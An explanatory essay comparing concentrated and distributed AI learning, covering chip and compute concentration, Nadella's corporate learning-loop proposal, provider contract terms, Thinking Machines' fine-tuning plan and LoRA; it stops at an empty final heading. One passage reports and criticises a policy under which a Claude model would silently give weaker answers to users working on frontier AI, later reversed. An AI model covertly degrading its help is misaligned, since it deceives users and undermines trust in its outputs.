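# Concentrated and distributed AI: should a few institutions do the learning, or society as a whole?

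## What it means for AI learning to be concentrated or distributed

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get their abilities from training. A computer repeatedly adjusts the model until its output fits text people have written and answers people have approved. Whoever can run this process can make AI better, and people disagree about how many institutions should be able to run it.

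*Learning capacity* is the ability to make AI systems better. It takes computing power, data, feedback from use, skilled people and the right to change the model. In a *concentrated future*, a few institutions hold most learning capacity and everyone else uses the systems they provide. In a *distributed future*, many people, organisations and countries can train, change and own AI systems.

Most real arrangements fall between the two. Suppose the doctors at a hospital want a model to draft discharge letters, the summaries sent to a patient and their family doctor. The hospital's share in the learning would depend on whether it rented a model from a company, adapted one to its own letters, owned one outright, or helped write the rules that such models must follow.

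### How a model learns

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The numbers inside the function that determine those probabilities are its *weights*. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, which are close to random before training.

Training starts with a large collection of text. For each position in a passage, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next, and computes an error of −log p. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.1; if it gave 0.01, the error is about 4.6. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well, and because some of that text comes from pharmacology books, it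 has also learned some pharmacology. *Compute* is the computing power this takes. Training a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general models of its time, takes many thousands of chips running together for weeks or months.

After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on feedback. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the training program adjusts the first model's weights towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also use tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. Much of *alignment* (making a system follow the goals and values it is meant to have) happens during this training, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer. For example, a paid rater may prefer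 the more fluent of two hospital discharge letters, while a ward pharmacist may prefer the one that lists the drugs the patient should stop taking.

*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes an existing model's weights for a particular use. The hospital might take a finished model and train it on several thousand of its own letters, with the doctors' corrections. Engineers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small added set, which is much cheaper.

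Ordinary use of a trained model does not change its weights, so if a doctor corrects a wrong dose on Monday, the model can make the same mistake on Tuesday. The correction improves the model only if somebody stores it, has the right to use it and trains on it. Prompts, actions and corrections of this kind are *usage data*. In a hospital, they contain what the staff know about their own patients, the sort of local knowledge on which the economist Friedrich Hayek based a case against central planning. *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, a 2024 paper from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), divides the life of a model into training, fine-tuning and deployment. Usage data connects deployment back to training. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) lists such feedback loops among the reasons why a lead in AI might last: a provider (a company that runs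 a model and sells or gives access to it) with more users collects more data, builds a better model and so attracts more users.

### Four things that can spread separately

"Spreading AI" can mean spreading access to it, the ability to train it, ownership of the result, or the power to set its rules. An arrangement may spread one of these without spreading the others.

Access to AI has spread furthest. OpenAI alone serves around one billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's inputs. A hospital that has only access sends a patient's notes to a company's servers and gets back a drafted letter.

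The ability to train is much rarer. The hospital has years of real letters and staff who can tell a good one from a bad one, which most developers lack, but it usually has few of the machines and engineers that training requires.

Owning a model means holding its weights, so that one can copy, run and change them without permission. Taking part in training a model does not guarantee owning it. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the examples and the provider keeps the adapted weights on its own servers. When the contract ends, a hospital that bought this service may be left with only the examples it supplied. By contrast, anyone may download, run and change the weights of an *open-weight model*, so the hospital can own a model that it could never have produced. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the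 open-weight developer Reflection, compares the two situations to renting and owning. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the new owner inherits every choice the original developer made about text and feedback, and often cannot see what those choices were.

Rules also govern what the model may do, who may use it, and when a version goes out of service. Providers set many of these rules through their terms of use and the way they train the model, and governments set others by law. The hospital could join a public body that writes standards for medical AI, which would give it a say over models that it neither trains nor owns.

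| What the hospital does | Who can train the model | Who holds the weights | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a model | The provider | The provider | The provider, within contract and law |
| Pays a provider to fine-tune one | The provider, with the hospital's examples | Usually the provider | Mostly the provider; the hospital chooses the examples |
| Runs an open-weight model on its own machines | The hospital, as far as its compute and staff allow | The hospital has its own copy | The hospital, within licence and law |
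| Rents a model and helps to write standards | The provider | The provider | The provider and the standards body |

Keeping the four apart also clears up some disagreements. Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, compares today's AI with the mainframe computers of the 1960s and expects a similar move outwards, with core models still trained centrally but personal adaptation happening on people's own devices. Boaz Barak starts from the same history in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), but sees AI systems growing and moving into ever larger data centres. He quotes Anthropic head Dario Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center" and asks who rules the country. Ahn and Barak would both like a more distributed future. Their descriptions can both be right, because Ahn is mostly describing use and adaptation, while Barak is describing frontier training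 and control.

### The layers of the industry

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), written for the Bank for International Settlements, divides the AI industry into five layers: computing hardware, data centres and cloud services, data and data tools, models, and applications. A slightly different division is more useful for the question of who learns: chips, large training runs, model weights, adaptation and applications.

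Chips are the most concentrated layer. Nvidia's designs supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google's and Amazon's designs supply much of the rest. The OECD brief's figure of 90% for Nvidia is from 2023 and covers only graphics processors, which leaves out Google's own type of chip. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic wafers that do the calculating and joins them to memory, which three firms make: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, so even a newcomer with money and a good design would have to wait for memory.

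Large training runs need their chips in one place or closely linked. Epoch AI calculated that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rented nearly all the compute they used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

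The five frontier labs with the most compute together use less than half of the world's working AI compute, according to tentative estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In the article's projection, if two companies hold 20% and their compute grows by a third faster than the world's each year, they hold 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. The projection assumes that nobody runs out of money or electricity, but it shows how quickly a modest difference in growth could leave little compute for everyone else. Konwinski (2026) writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a new version of a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in total and that universities are largely shut out. Konwinski is arguing against concentration, but the OECD's economists also describe high fixed costs as a barrier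 to entry.

The evidence on finished weights is more mixed. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and 453 active models, up from 22. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. Eight developers now offer the best available quality at some price, up from two developers three years earlier, and a model typically keeps that position for only a few months. Analysts at the European think tank cep had feared a winner-take-all market, but they also found this layer more competitive than they had expected.

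Those figures count makers, but customers are less spread out. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimates that three providers handle about 88% of the traffic that large American businesses send to language models through programming interfaces. Kostanyan cites this estimate in the World Economic Forum article. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China, and by mid-2026 most of the best open-weight models were Chinese.

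Far more organisations can adapt a model than can train one from scratch, because fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the compute. The hospital could do it, alone or with a contractor. But the firms that sell AI-related services are concentrated in a few places. Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, found 1,246 AI producers worth more than $500 million across all layers and 32 economies, about three quarters of them in the United States and China. Their category of data tools includes companies that supply human feedback for training, so the people who judge a model's answers may work for neither the developer nor the hospital.

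Applications, the products that people see, are the easiest layer to enter. A start-up can build a letter-writing tool for hospitals on top of someone else's model. In every economy that Rishabh and Shreeti studied, at least 44% of AI firms' investment deals went to companies that build applications. The OECD's economists see default settings, bundling and switching costs as the danger in this layer. For example, if a hospital's records system comes with a built-in AI model, the hospital may never choose a model itself.

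The largest firms also work in several layers, which is easy to miss when looking at each layer separately. Frost and colleagues found that the big listed American companies were active in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s and are now active in three or four. In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main online library of open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a push beyond chips into software and development tools. If the deal goes through, a hospital that downloads open weights to avoid the large providers will probably still get them from the company that designed its chips.

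*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the AI industry, based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Too much concentration is a risk in all four, though at different layers of the industry, and the suppliers of chips and compute do well in each. Cheap and plentiful models would therefore not by themselves make the industry distributed.

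Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen looked for working alternatives at the same layers. Their study for the Decentralization Research Center, *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study such alternatives, three case studies written by the builders themselves, and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else. They concluded that AI development need not end in concentration, that the alternatives do not depend on matching frontier systems, and that most of them fall outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems.

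The first of these results is well supported, because it agrees with what Epoch AI and the OECD measured by quite different methods. It is easier to read too much into the claim about the other layers. A working system shows that something is possible, but it is little evidence of how many people use it or how it compares with what a large provider sells. The interviewees also had reasons to think well of the alternatives. Whether a model needs to match the frontier surely depends on the task. A model some months behind the best may write good discharge letters but be a poor choice for defending the hospital's network against an attacker with a newer one.

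### Power, resilience and accountability

Three tests, applied to each case, are a better guide than market shares to whether an arrangement is good for the people who live with it.

The test of power is who can impose a decision on others who object. If a provider retires the model that the hospital rents, the doctors must move to the new version even if its letters are no better. If the hospital holds the weights, it can keep the old version, but it can now impose its own decisions on its staff and patients. Being able to leave matters as much as having a vote. A hospital that can change provider in a week is in a much stronger position than one that would need two years, even under identical contracts.

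Running a local copy of a model makes a hospital resilient to some failures but not others. If the provider's servers go down, the company closes, or a government cuts off access, the hospital can keep using its copy, provided it has the machines and staff to run it. A local copy doesn't protect against a hidden error in the model. If five hundred hospitals each run their own copy of the same weights, no outage can stop them all, but all five hundred may leave the same drug off a patient's letter.

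Accountability concerns who has to explain and repair a model's mistake. A hospital that rents a model has to answer to the patient, but only the provider can change the weights, so the repair may depend largely on whether the contract or the law obliges the provider to act. A hospital that runs its own model can make the repair itself if it has the skill, but has fewer others to turn to if it does not. If one company trained the model, another fine-tuned it and the hospital deployed it, they may first have to find out which of them introduced the error.

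## Microsoft's proposal that companies keep what AI learns from their work

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued in two posts on X in the summer of 2026 that companies should store the corrections their employees make to AI and learn from them, instead of leaving this to the model's provider. His proposal would distribute learning among companies. A few developers might still make the big general models, but each company would own the part that contains knowledge of its business.

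Nadella's first post, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", appeared on 14 June (Miami Herald, *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning*). It distinguishes a company's human capital, the knowledge, judgment and relationships of its staff, from its "token capital", the AI capability it builds and owns. Nadella argues that a company should join the two in a "learning loop" in which each adds to the other, and he thinks building this loop matters more than picking the best model. Otherwise, he says, a few models could drain value from the rest of the economy, much as outsourcing hollowed out industrial regions. The Free Press Journal quotes his proposed test, which is whether a company can replace a general model without losing the "company veteran" expertise in its learning system.

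On 12 July Nadella published "The Reverse Information Paradox". The title refers to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962: a buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for nothing. Nadella argues that with AI it is the buyer who reveals information, because a company has to show how it works to get good answers, and so gives up know-how as well as money. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* reproduces most of the post, including its list of what leaks: prompts, the tools that AI agents use, and above all corrections. One correction reveals little, but ten thousand by an insurer's claims staff would show how the insurer decides which claims to investigate.

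Nadella wants a boundary around each company that none of this crosses without consent. As PPC Land points out, he doesn't estimate how much know-how providers gain, and he names no Microsoft product or contract term that would create the boundary.

### How a learning loop works

Take a law firm that uses a model to review contracts for clients who are buying companies.

1. An associate asks the model to list the risky clauses in a contract. The model misses one that lets an important customer cancel if the company changes hands. The associate adds it and notes why it matters.
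2. The firm's software stores the contract, the model's answer, the corrected answer and the note.
3. A partner checks the correction, because associates also make mistakes, and turns it into a test: the same contract, with a list of what a good review must mention. People in the industry call a set of such tests an *eval*.
4. An engineer changes the system. The cheap way is to add a rule to the model's instructions, or to have the software find similar past corrections and put them in the prompt. The expensive way is to fine-tune a model on the stored corrections.
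5. The firm runs all its tests again and keeps the change only if the results improve overall. A new rule might catch the missing clause and also produce false alarms in fifty other contracts.

A firm can do most of this without training a model. The benefit goes to whoever holds the record and is allowed to use it. If the provider trains on the correction, the improvement may reach every customer, including rival law firms, whereas a correction the firm keeps to itself improves only that firm.

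The loop may work less well than Nadella hopes. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he concedes that earlier fine-tuning "kind of didn't work" because companies lacked the tools and a way to collect the data, though he believes they now have both. *Satya Nadella’s Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)*, a mostly sympathetic commentary, warns that capturing a company's unspoken know-how in a model is "not a technological given". The lawyer's correction records what changed, but the reason for it may have come up only in a phone call with the client. Without that reason, the system may apply one client's preference to every client.

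### Whether providers learn from their customers

Under standard contracts, AI companies mostly do not train on business customers' data. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit it from training models on a customer's inputs or the outputs the model returns. The customer keeps its rights to the inputs and owns the outputs. OpenAI likewise does not train on business customers' content unless they separately agree, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Google's 2025 terms also required permission to train on cloud customers' data, but allowed Google to use prompts from the free version of its Gemini programming interface to improve its products.

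If the associate corrects the model through the firm's business account, the provider has promised not to train on the correction. Nadella's complaint that providers "reserve the right to learn from customer usage and interaction data" is therefore wrong about these business contracts.

The complaint is much closer to the truth for personal accounts. ConductAtlas shows from OpenAI's terms of use that the company may train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. Anthropic may do the same, and ConductAtlas' *Claude.ai Terms of Service* adds that opting out does not cover feedback or conversations that Anthropic flags for safety review.

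Which rules apply depends on the type of account, whatever the work. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to its free and paid individual plans, and to the coding and office agents that people use through them. If an associate pastes a client's contract into a personal paid account, those terms apply, and Anthropic may train on the conversation unless the associate has changed the setting. A firm can lose know-how this way even if it has negotiated an excellent business contract.

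Business contracts have gaps too. Anthropic can use any feedback a customer chooses to send about the service, so a comment sent to the company may lack the protection given to a correction typed into a conversation. Anthropic can also change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. A firm that gets its AI inside another company's software also has to read that company's terms. In July 2026 HubSpot, which sells marketing software, withdrew new terms four days after publishing them. PPC Land reports that customers had asked how a setting for training HubSpot's models interacted with a feature that used customer accounts to build a shared commercial dataset.

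A customer also cannot inspect a provider's training runs, so it has to rely on the contract and on the provider's concern for its reputation. But Nadella's advice applies even if providers keep their promises. Under a business contract, probably nobody learns from a correction, because the provider has agreed not to and the customer hasn't stored it, so the associate corrects the same clause again the following week.

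### Training on a provider's answers

Nadella has a stronger case when he complains that learning flows in one direction. He finds it ironic that developers claim a right to train on public data and then restrict what others may learn from their models. One way to learn from a model is *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers. This can transfer some of the first model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

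OpenAI's *Business Terms* bar customers from using its models' answers to develop AI models that compete with its products. The terms make exceptions for models that sort or classify data, if the customer does not distribute or sell them, and for fine-tuning models that OpenAI offers. Anthropic's restriction is wider because it bars customers from using the service to build any competing "product or service".

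These terms affect the learning loop because the record that the law firm stores contains the model's answer as well as the lawyer's correction. Under Anthropic's terms, the firm owns both but may not use them to train any model it likes. An in-house model that sorts contracts by type would be within OpenAI's exception. The wording leaves unclear whether an open-weight model that the firm fine-tuned to review contracts would compete with a general assistant that also reviews them. A cautious firm would train only on text its lawyers wrote, and it will have less of that as models do more of the drafting.

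Developers have a commercial reason for the restriction, since a rival could otherwise cheaply copy what cost billions to make. Anthropic also gives a safety reason. In its *System Card* (2026), the document on tests and safeguards released with its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June, the company wrote that it worried about helping other developers build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it.

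Anthropic therefore added a technical safeguard. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. When a user asked for help with developing frontier models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems for large training runs, Fable 5 would give a less effective answer without telling the user. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or adding a small set of weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison, a programmer, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

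After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy on 11 June. Fable 5 would now visibly hand such requests to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner.

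Critics disagreed about what Anthropic had done wrong. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the secrecy a serious mistake but said Anthropic was entitled to keep others from using its frontier models to build their own. Konwinski objected that Anthropic had assumed the decision "was theirs to make". The reversal addresses the first criticism but not the second, because Anthropic still decides which research its best public model will help with.

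A law firm would almost never trigger this safeguard, but any hidden degradation would undermine a learning loop. The customer would store the weakened answers and might spend weeks rewriting instructions that were fine. Using private tests, the customer could find that the answers had become worse, but not that the provider had degraded them on purpose.

### A law firm changes model

Suppose the firm's provider announces a large price rise. Anthropic, for instance, can change its published prices on 30 days' notice. Over two years the firm has collected 6,000 corrections and 400 tests, which it keeps in its own storage along with its *workflows* (the instructions, the order of steps and the points at which a lawyer must approve the result).

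The firm runs the 400 tests on a rival model. The old model passes 360, and the new one passes 310. The firm then spends two weeks rewriting instructions and supplying relevant past corrections, after which the new model passes 350. The partners can read the 50 reviews it still gets wrong and decide whether the lower price is worth those errors. Any weights the firm adapted for the old model are useless with the new one, but the firm can fine-tune the new model on the same corrections. Switching therefore takes some weeks of work, but the firm keeps nearly everything it has learned.

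Now suppose the provider holds it all. The corrections are in old conversations, the workflows are in the provider's tool for building assistants, and the adapted weights are on its servers. The firm may still own the text, but under Anthropic's terms a customer's access ends with the contract, and owning the text is little use if nobody exported a copy. The firm leaves with only what its lawyers remember, so it has no tests to show whether the new model is worse than the old one, and associates start correcting the same mistakes again.

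The first firm may get a better price without leaving, because its provider knows it could leave. It is also better prepared if the provider ends the relationship. Anthropic can terminate a contract on 30 days' notice. It can suspend a customer sooner for reasons that include a material rise in Anthropic's costs, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses from a suspension.

In either case, the firm is responsible to its clients for a missed clause. Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for checking answers and limit most claims to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the firm keeps its own records, it can at least show what the model produced and who approved it.

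### Dependence on the cloud

Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, agrees that companies should be able to switch models but asks who profits if they all can. When customers can easily replace one model with another, developers have to compete on price, and a larger share of customers' spending can go to the computing power, storage and data management tools they buy alongside the model. Microsoft sells these through its cloud business, Azure.

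Sofi argues that Microsoft has done this before. It licensed its MS-DOS operating system to any computer maker that wanted it. The makers then undercut one another with nearly identical machines, and Microsoft kept the profitable part of the business.

Amazon has about 28% of the cloud market by Sofi's figures, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% and Oracle 4%. Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in Microsoft's 2025 financial year, while Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, brings in $2–4 billion a year by one estimate. Microsoft's Foundry service offers more than 11,000 models from many developers, but customers use Azure's billing and surrounding tools whichever model they pick.

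Microsoft clearly stands to profit from its advice, as do others who give similar advice. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, notes that Alex Karp, whom Nadella quotes, runs Palantir, which sells software for using any model without exposing company data. These interests are a reason to check their claims, as with the contracts above, but they don't make the advice wrong.

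Market shares alone don't show that a company would be worse off depending on a cloud than on a model. The three largest clouds have 63% of their market, while Menlo Ventures estimated an 88% share for three model providers among large American businesses, though the two figures measure different things.

Sofi's point about the difficulty of leaving is more persuasive. The law firm changed models in a few weeks, but changing clouds could mean rebuilding the storage, the software that moves data around and the connections between them, and retraining the people who run these systems. A shortage of computing power further weakens a customer's threat to leave. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft was short of capacity and was turning away new AI labs that wanted to rent its chips. If other clouds are just as full, a dissatisfied customer can't move to them.

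The most ambitious form of the learning loop also ties a customer to Microsoft. When the interviewer suggested to Nadella that deep customisation was possible only with MAI models, which Microsoft makes, he agreed. A law firm that put its expertise into an adapted MAI model would still have its corrections and tests, but it would have to repeat the training to use another developer's model. By the standard of Nadella's June essay, that firm would be less independent than one that kept its expertise in records any model can use.

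### What remains of the advice

Companies should still do most of what Nadella recommends, and Sofi agrees. They should keep their data and tests in formats that other systems can read, and try other models often enough to know that they could switch. Sofi would also have them limit their use of cloud services that only one provider offers, and keep a second provider in use where practical. Customers can't remove every obstacle to switching themselves, which is why the EU's Data Act and a British inquiry into cloud services address the problem.

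The tests are the best place to start, because they are cheap and useful even to a firm that never changes provider. Nadella told Stratechery that private tests may be the most important intellectual property a firm creates. *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports on another Nadella essay, published on 6 December. In it, he says that models are already capable enough for much office work and that companies should ask how much intelligence a task is worth. A law firm, for example, can answer that only if it can measure whether a cheaper model still finds the important clauses.

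Smaller companies will get less out of the rest of the proposal. PPC Land notes that Nadella does not explain how a firm without engineers would build its own training environment. A two-lawyer firm could make tests by collecting fifty old contracts and writing down what a good review of each should contain, but it could not realistically train a model. It might do better to pool its tests with other firms' through a bar association, if it can first remove clients' confidential information.

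The proposal also covers employers but not their employees. When the associate corrects the model, the associate's judgment goes into a record that the firm owns and keeps after the associate leaves. Nadella writes that human capital "only becomes more valuable" as token capital grows. That could be true of a firm's staff as a whole but not of an associate whose best habits any colleague can now call up. His argument about buyers largely applies to the associate too, who gives away know-how in order to use the tool and has no contract that says who may learn from that know-how.

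## Thinking Machines Lab's plan for models that users retrain

Nadella would keep most of a company's expertise in records outside the model, so that the company can switch models. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in February 2025, wants companies to train their expertise into the model itself. It sells a fine-tuning tool called Tinker, and in July 2026 it released the weights of its own model, Inkling, for anyone to change. The company's central claim, in its 10 July essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, is that AI has to learn where people work, because that is where useful knowledge is. This claim is as much about economics as technology, and two economists had already reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting point.

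### From local knowledge to local models

The essay's first examples are a chef working on a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging a display. Both use know-how that outsiders can't easily infer from their actions, and both revise it as customers respond. The shop next door has different aims and methods. Thinking Machines concludes that nobody can record such knowledge in a database once and for all.

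The theory behind the plan comes from two older works. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, someone can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but usually can't explain how.

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) was about whole economies. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets for a country. Hayek replied that no board could get the information. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as which lorry is about to leave half empty, and is out of date by the time a report reaches the capital. Hayek therefore wanted the person on the spot to decide, using market prices to learn what mattered about the rest of the economy.

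Thinking Machines compares a model in a distant data centre to a central planner. It argues that central planning failed because of the kind of knowledge that production needs, so a more intelligent planner would have failed too. It allows for exceptions such as chess, where the strongest engines learned by playing against themselves, and mathematics, where frontier models now solve long-standing problems on their own. In both, people can state the goal exactly and the rules are the same everywhere, so the machine does not need knowledge that only local people have. The company thinks most work is different.

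The essay concludes that AI must be as distributed as the knowledge it uses. Each organisation should fine-tune a model on what its people know and keep doing so as they learn more. People also have to stay involved in the work, because otherwise they stop producing new knowledge. Its example is Toyota, which in 2014 put expert craftsmen back on its automated production lines so that people would know enough to improve the machines.

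The company also argues that a lab selling one model to everybody gains by absorbing whatever makes its customers different, while a lab selling customisation gains when they stay different. This argument also serves the company's commercial interests. *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company's revenue comes from Tinker, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, and that it does not aim to make money from Inkling.

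The weakest step in the argument is from local knowledge to local weights. A company can give a model a lot of local knowledge through prompts, as the law firm did with its stored corrections. Polanyi's point offers a defense. A lawyer who can't state a rule can't write it into a prompt, but can still correct 5,000 answers, and training may find the pattern in the corrections. But then the lawyer's unspoken knowledge is in a file that anyone with access can copy.

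### How AI could favour central control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that Hayek was right about his own time, but that powerful AI weakens both of his reasons for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. AI can turn local knowledge into data that can be copied, and it lets one decision-maker handle far more data.

Suppose a café chain must decide who chooses what each branch sells. The branch manager knows 90% of what matters and head office knows 50%, and each percentage point is worth one point of value. Head office can also coordinate the branches, for example by buying in bulk and moving stock between them, which adds 20 points. Local control is then worth 90 points and central control 50 + 20 = 70, so the manager should decide.

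Now head office trains a model on every receipt, customer review and manager's correction, which raises its share to 85%. Central control is worth 85 + 20 = 105, and local control is still worth 90. Head office still knows less than the manager, but central control is now worth more because the gap in knowledge has become smaller than the gain from coordination.

Thinking Machines would answer that head office has only a snapshot. If the snapshot lost three points a month as tastes and suppliers changed, head office would fall to 70% after five months and the two would be level. But a chain that collects data from its tills every evening can keep its model up to date, so the answer works only for knowledge that head office can't keep collecting.

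Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's own model is about people's incentives. It has a head office, two managers and two cafés. No contract can specify everything, so each manager decides how much effort to put into things like learning the neighbourhood's tastes. The parties later divide the proceeds by the *Shapley value*, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. A café's owner can bargain harder, because they could threaten to run it without the others.

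Call the value of a little extra effort 1 when a manager works with head office and one café. If the manager owns the café, the bargaining rule gives this value a weight of one sixth. It also gives a weight of one half to what the manager could earn alone, which is a fraction α of that value. If head office owns both cafés, the manager can earn nothing alone, but coordination multiplies the value by λ, still with a weight of one sixth. All other terms in the manager's reward are the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore gives the manager the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

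λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers could get 20% of the value on their own, coordination would have to multiply the value of their effort by more than 1.6 for central ownership to be better. But head office also works harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can sometimes be better even below this threshold.

The formula applies only if head office can own the knowledge. If the knowledge stays in the managers' heads, head office and one manager can't make use of the other manager's café, so owning it brings them nothing. Central ownership then only takes away what each manager could have earned alone, and local ownership is better, as Hayek thought. AI changes this by making the knowledge transferable. It can extract facts from old records, learn experts' habits from transcripts of their work, and find patterns that nobody working there had noticed.

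The economists also include limits on attention. If there are N managers and head office can handle only K of their cafés, central ownership wins when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

If there are 100 cafés, α is 0.2 and head office can handle 20 of them, coordination would have to multiply the value of effort by a factor of about 6. If AI lets head office handle all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

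Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retail. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store stocked. The four largest firms' share of retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These examples show that head offices use information to take over decisions when they can, but they are weak evidence about AI because nearly all of the change came before it and retail chains also grew for other reasons. The economists caution that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

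They also give conditions under which local control would survive:

- Some knowledge resists recording. People are still better at reading a face or handling a rare case with few precedents, and unusual personal tastes are hard to predict. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this human advantage to shrink.
- Some decisions can't wait for a distant computer. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there must act on its own. Even among machines, somebody on the spot may need authority to deal with events that no contract foresaw.
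- Law can require it, through merger control, privacy rules, rights to move data or professional licences. People may also simply want a human judge or therapist.
- Local decisions may be better in turbulent periods, when quick reactions matter most.

Local control can become practical if head office can transfer its knowledge to the branches. Open-weight models arguably make this possible, because an independent café can download general abilities that once required a large organisation. The economists add that central control would still be better where branches depend heavily on one another, because they need to coordinate. By this reasoning, Thinking Machines' plan should suit independent clinics, law firms and restaurants better than supermarket chains.

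Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are mainly concerned with who makes decisions, and Thinking Machines with who trains the model, so both could be right about the same company. A chain that fine-tunes its own model keeps its managers' knowledge away from an AI provider, but its head office can copy that knowledge to every branch. Learning would be distributed among companies but more concentrated inside each one. The managers would have less bargaining power and, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn, less reason to develop their skills, which the company's future training data depends on.

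### Fine-tuning less than 1% of the weights

Small organisations can afford to fine-tune large models because they can leave almost all the weights unchanged. A model stores its weights in grids of numbers called *matrices*. In a typical step, the model represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers, x, and multiplies x by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, W, to get a new list. W has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning can change every one.

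*Low-rank adaptation*, usually shortened to LoRA, leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it. The first, A, turns the list of 4,096 numbers into a list of 16. The second, B, turns the 16 numbers back into 4,096, and the model adds these to the result from W:

output = Wx + BAx.

A and B have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the number in W. The *rank* is 16, the dimension A and B share, and it limits how many independent kinds of change the update can make. Every entry in B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

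Training software must keep several extra numbers in memory for every weight it adjusts, so adjusting far fewer weights saves a lot of memory. The updates are also small enough that a provider can keep one copy of the large model running and apply each customer's update to that customer's requests. Thinking Machines launched Tinker with this method, which lets many customers share the same machines.

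A rank-16 update is usually large enough to teach a model a house style or a way of judging cases, but it's poorly suited to storing a large body of new facts. It also works only with the model it was trained with. LoRA makes adapting a very large model much cheaper, but the owner still needs machines that can hold and run the whole model.

### Tinker and Inkling

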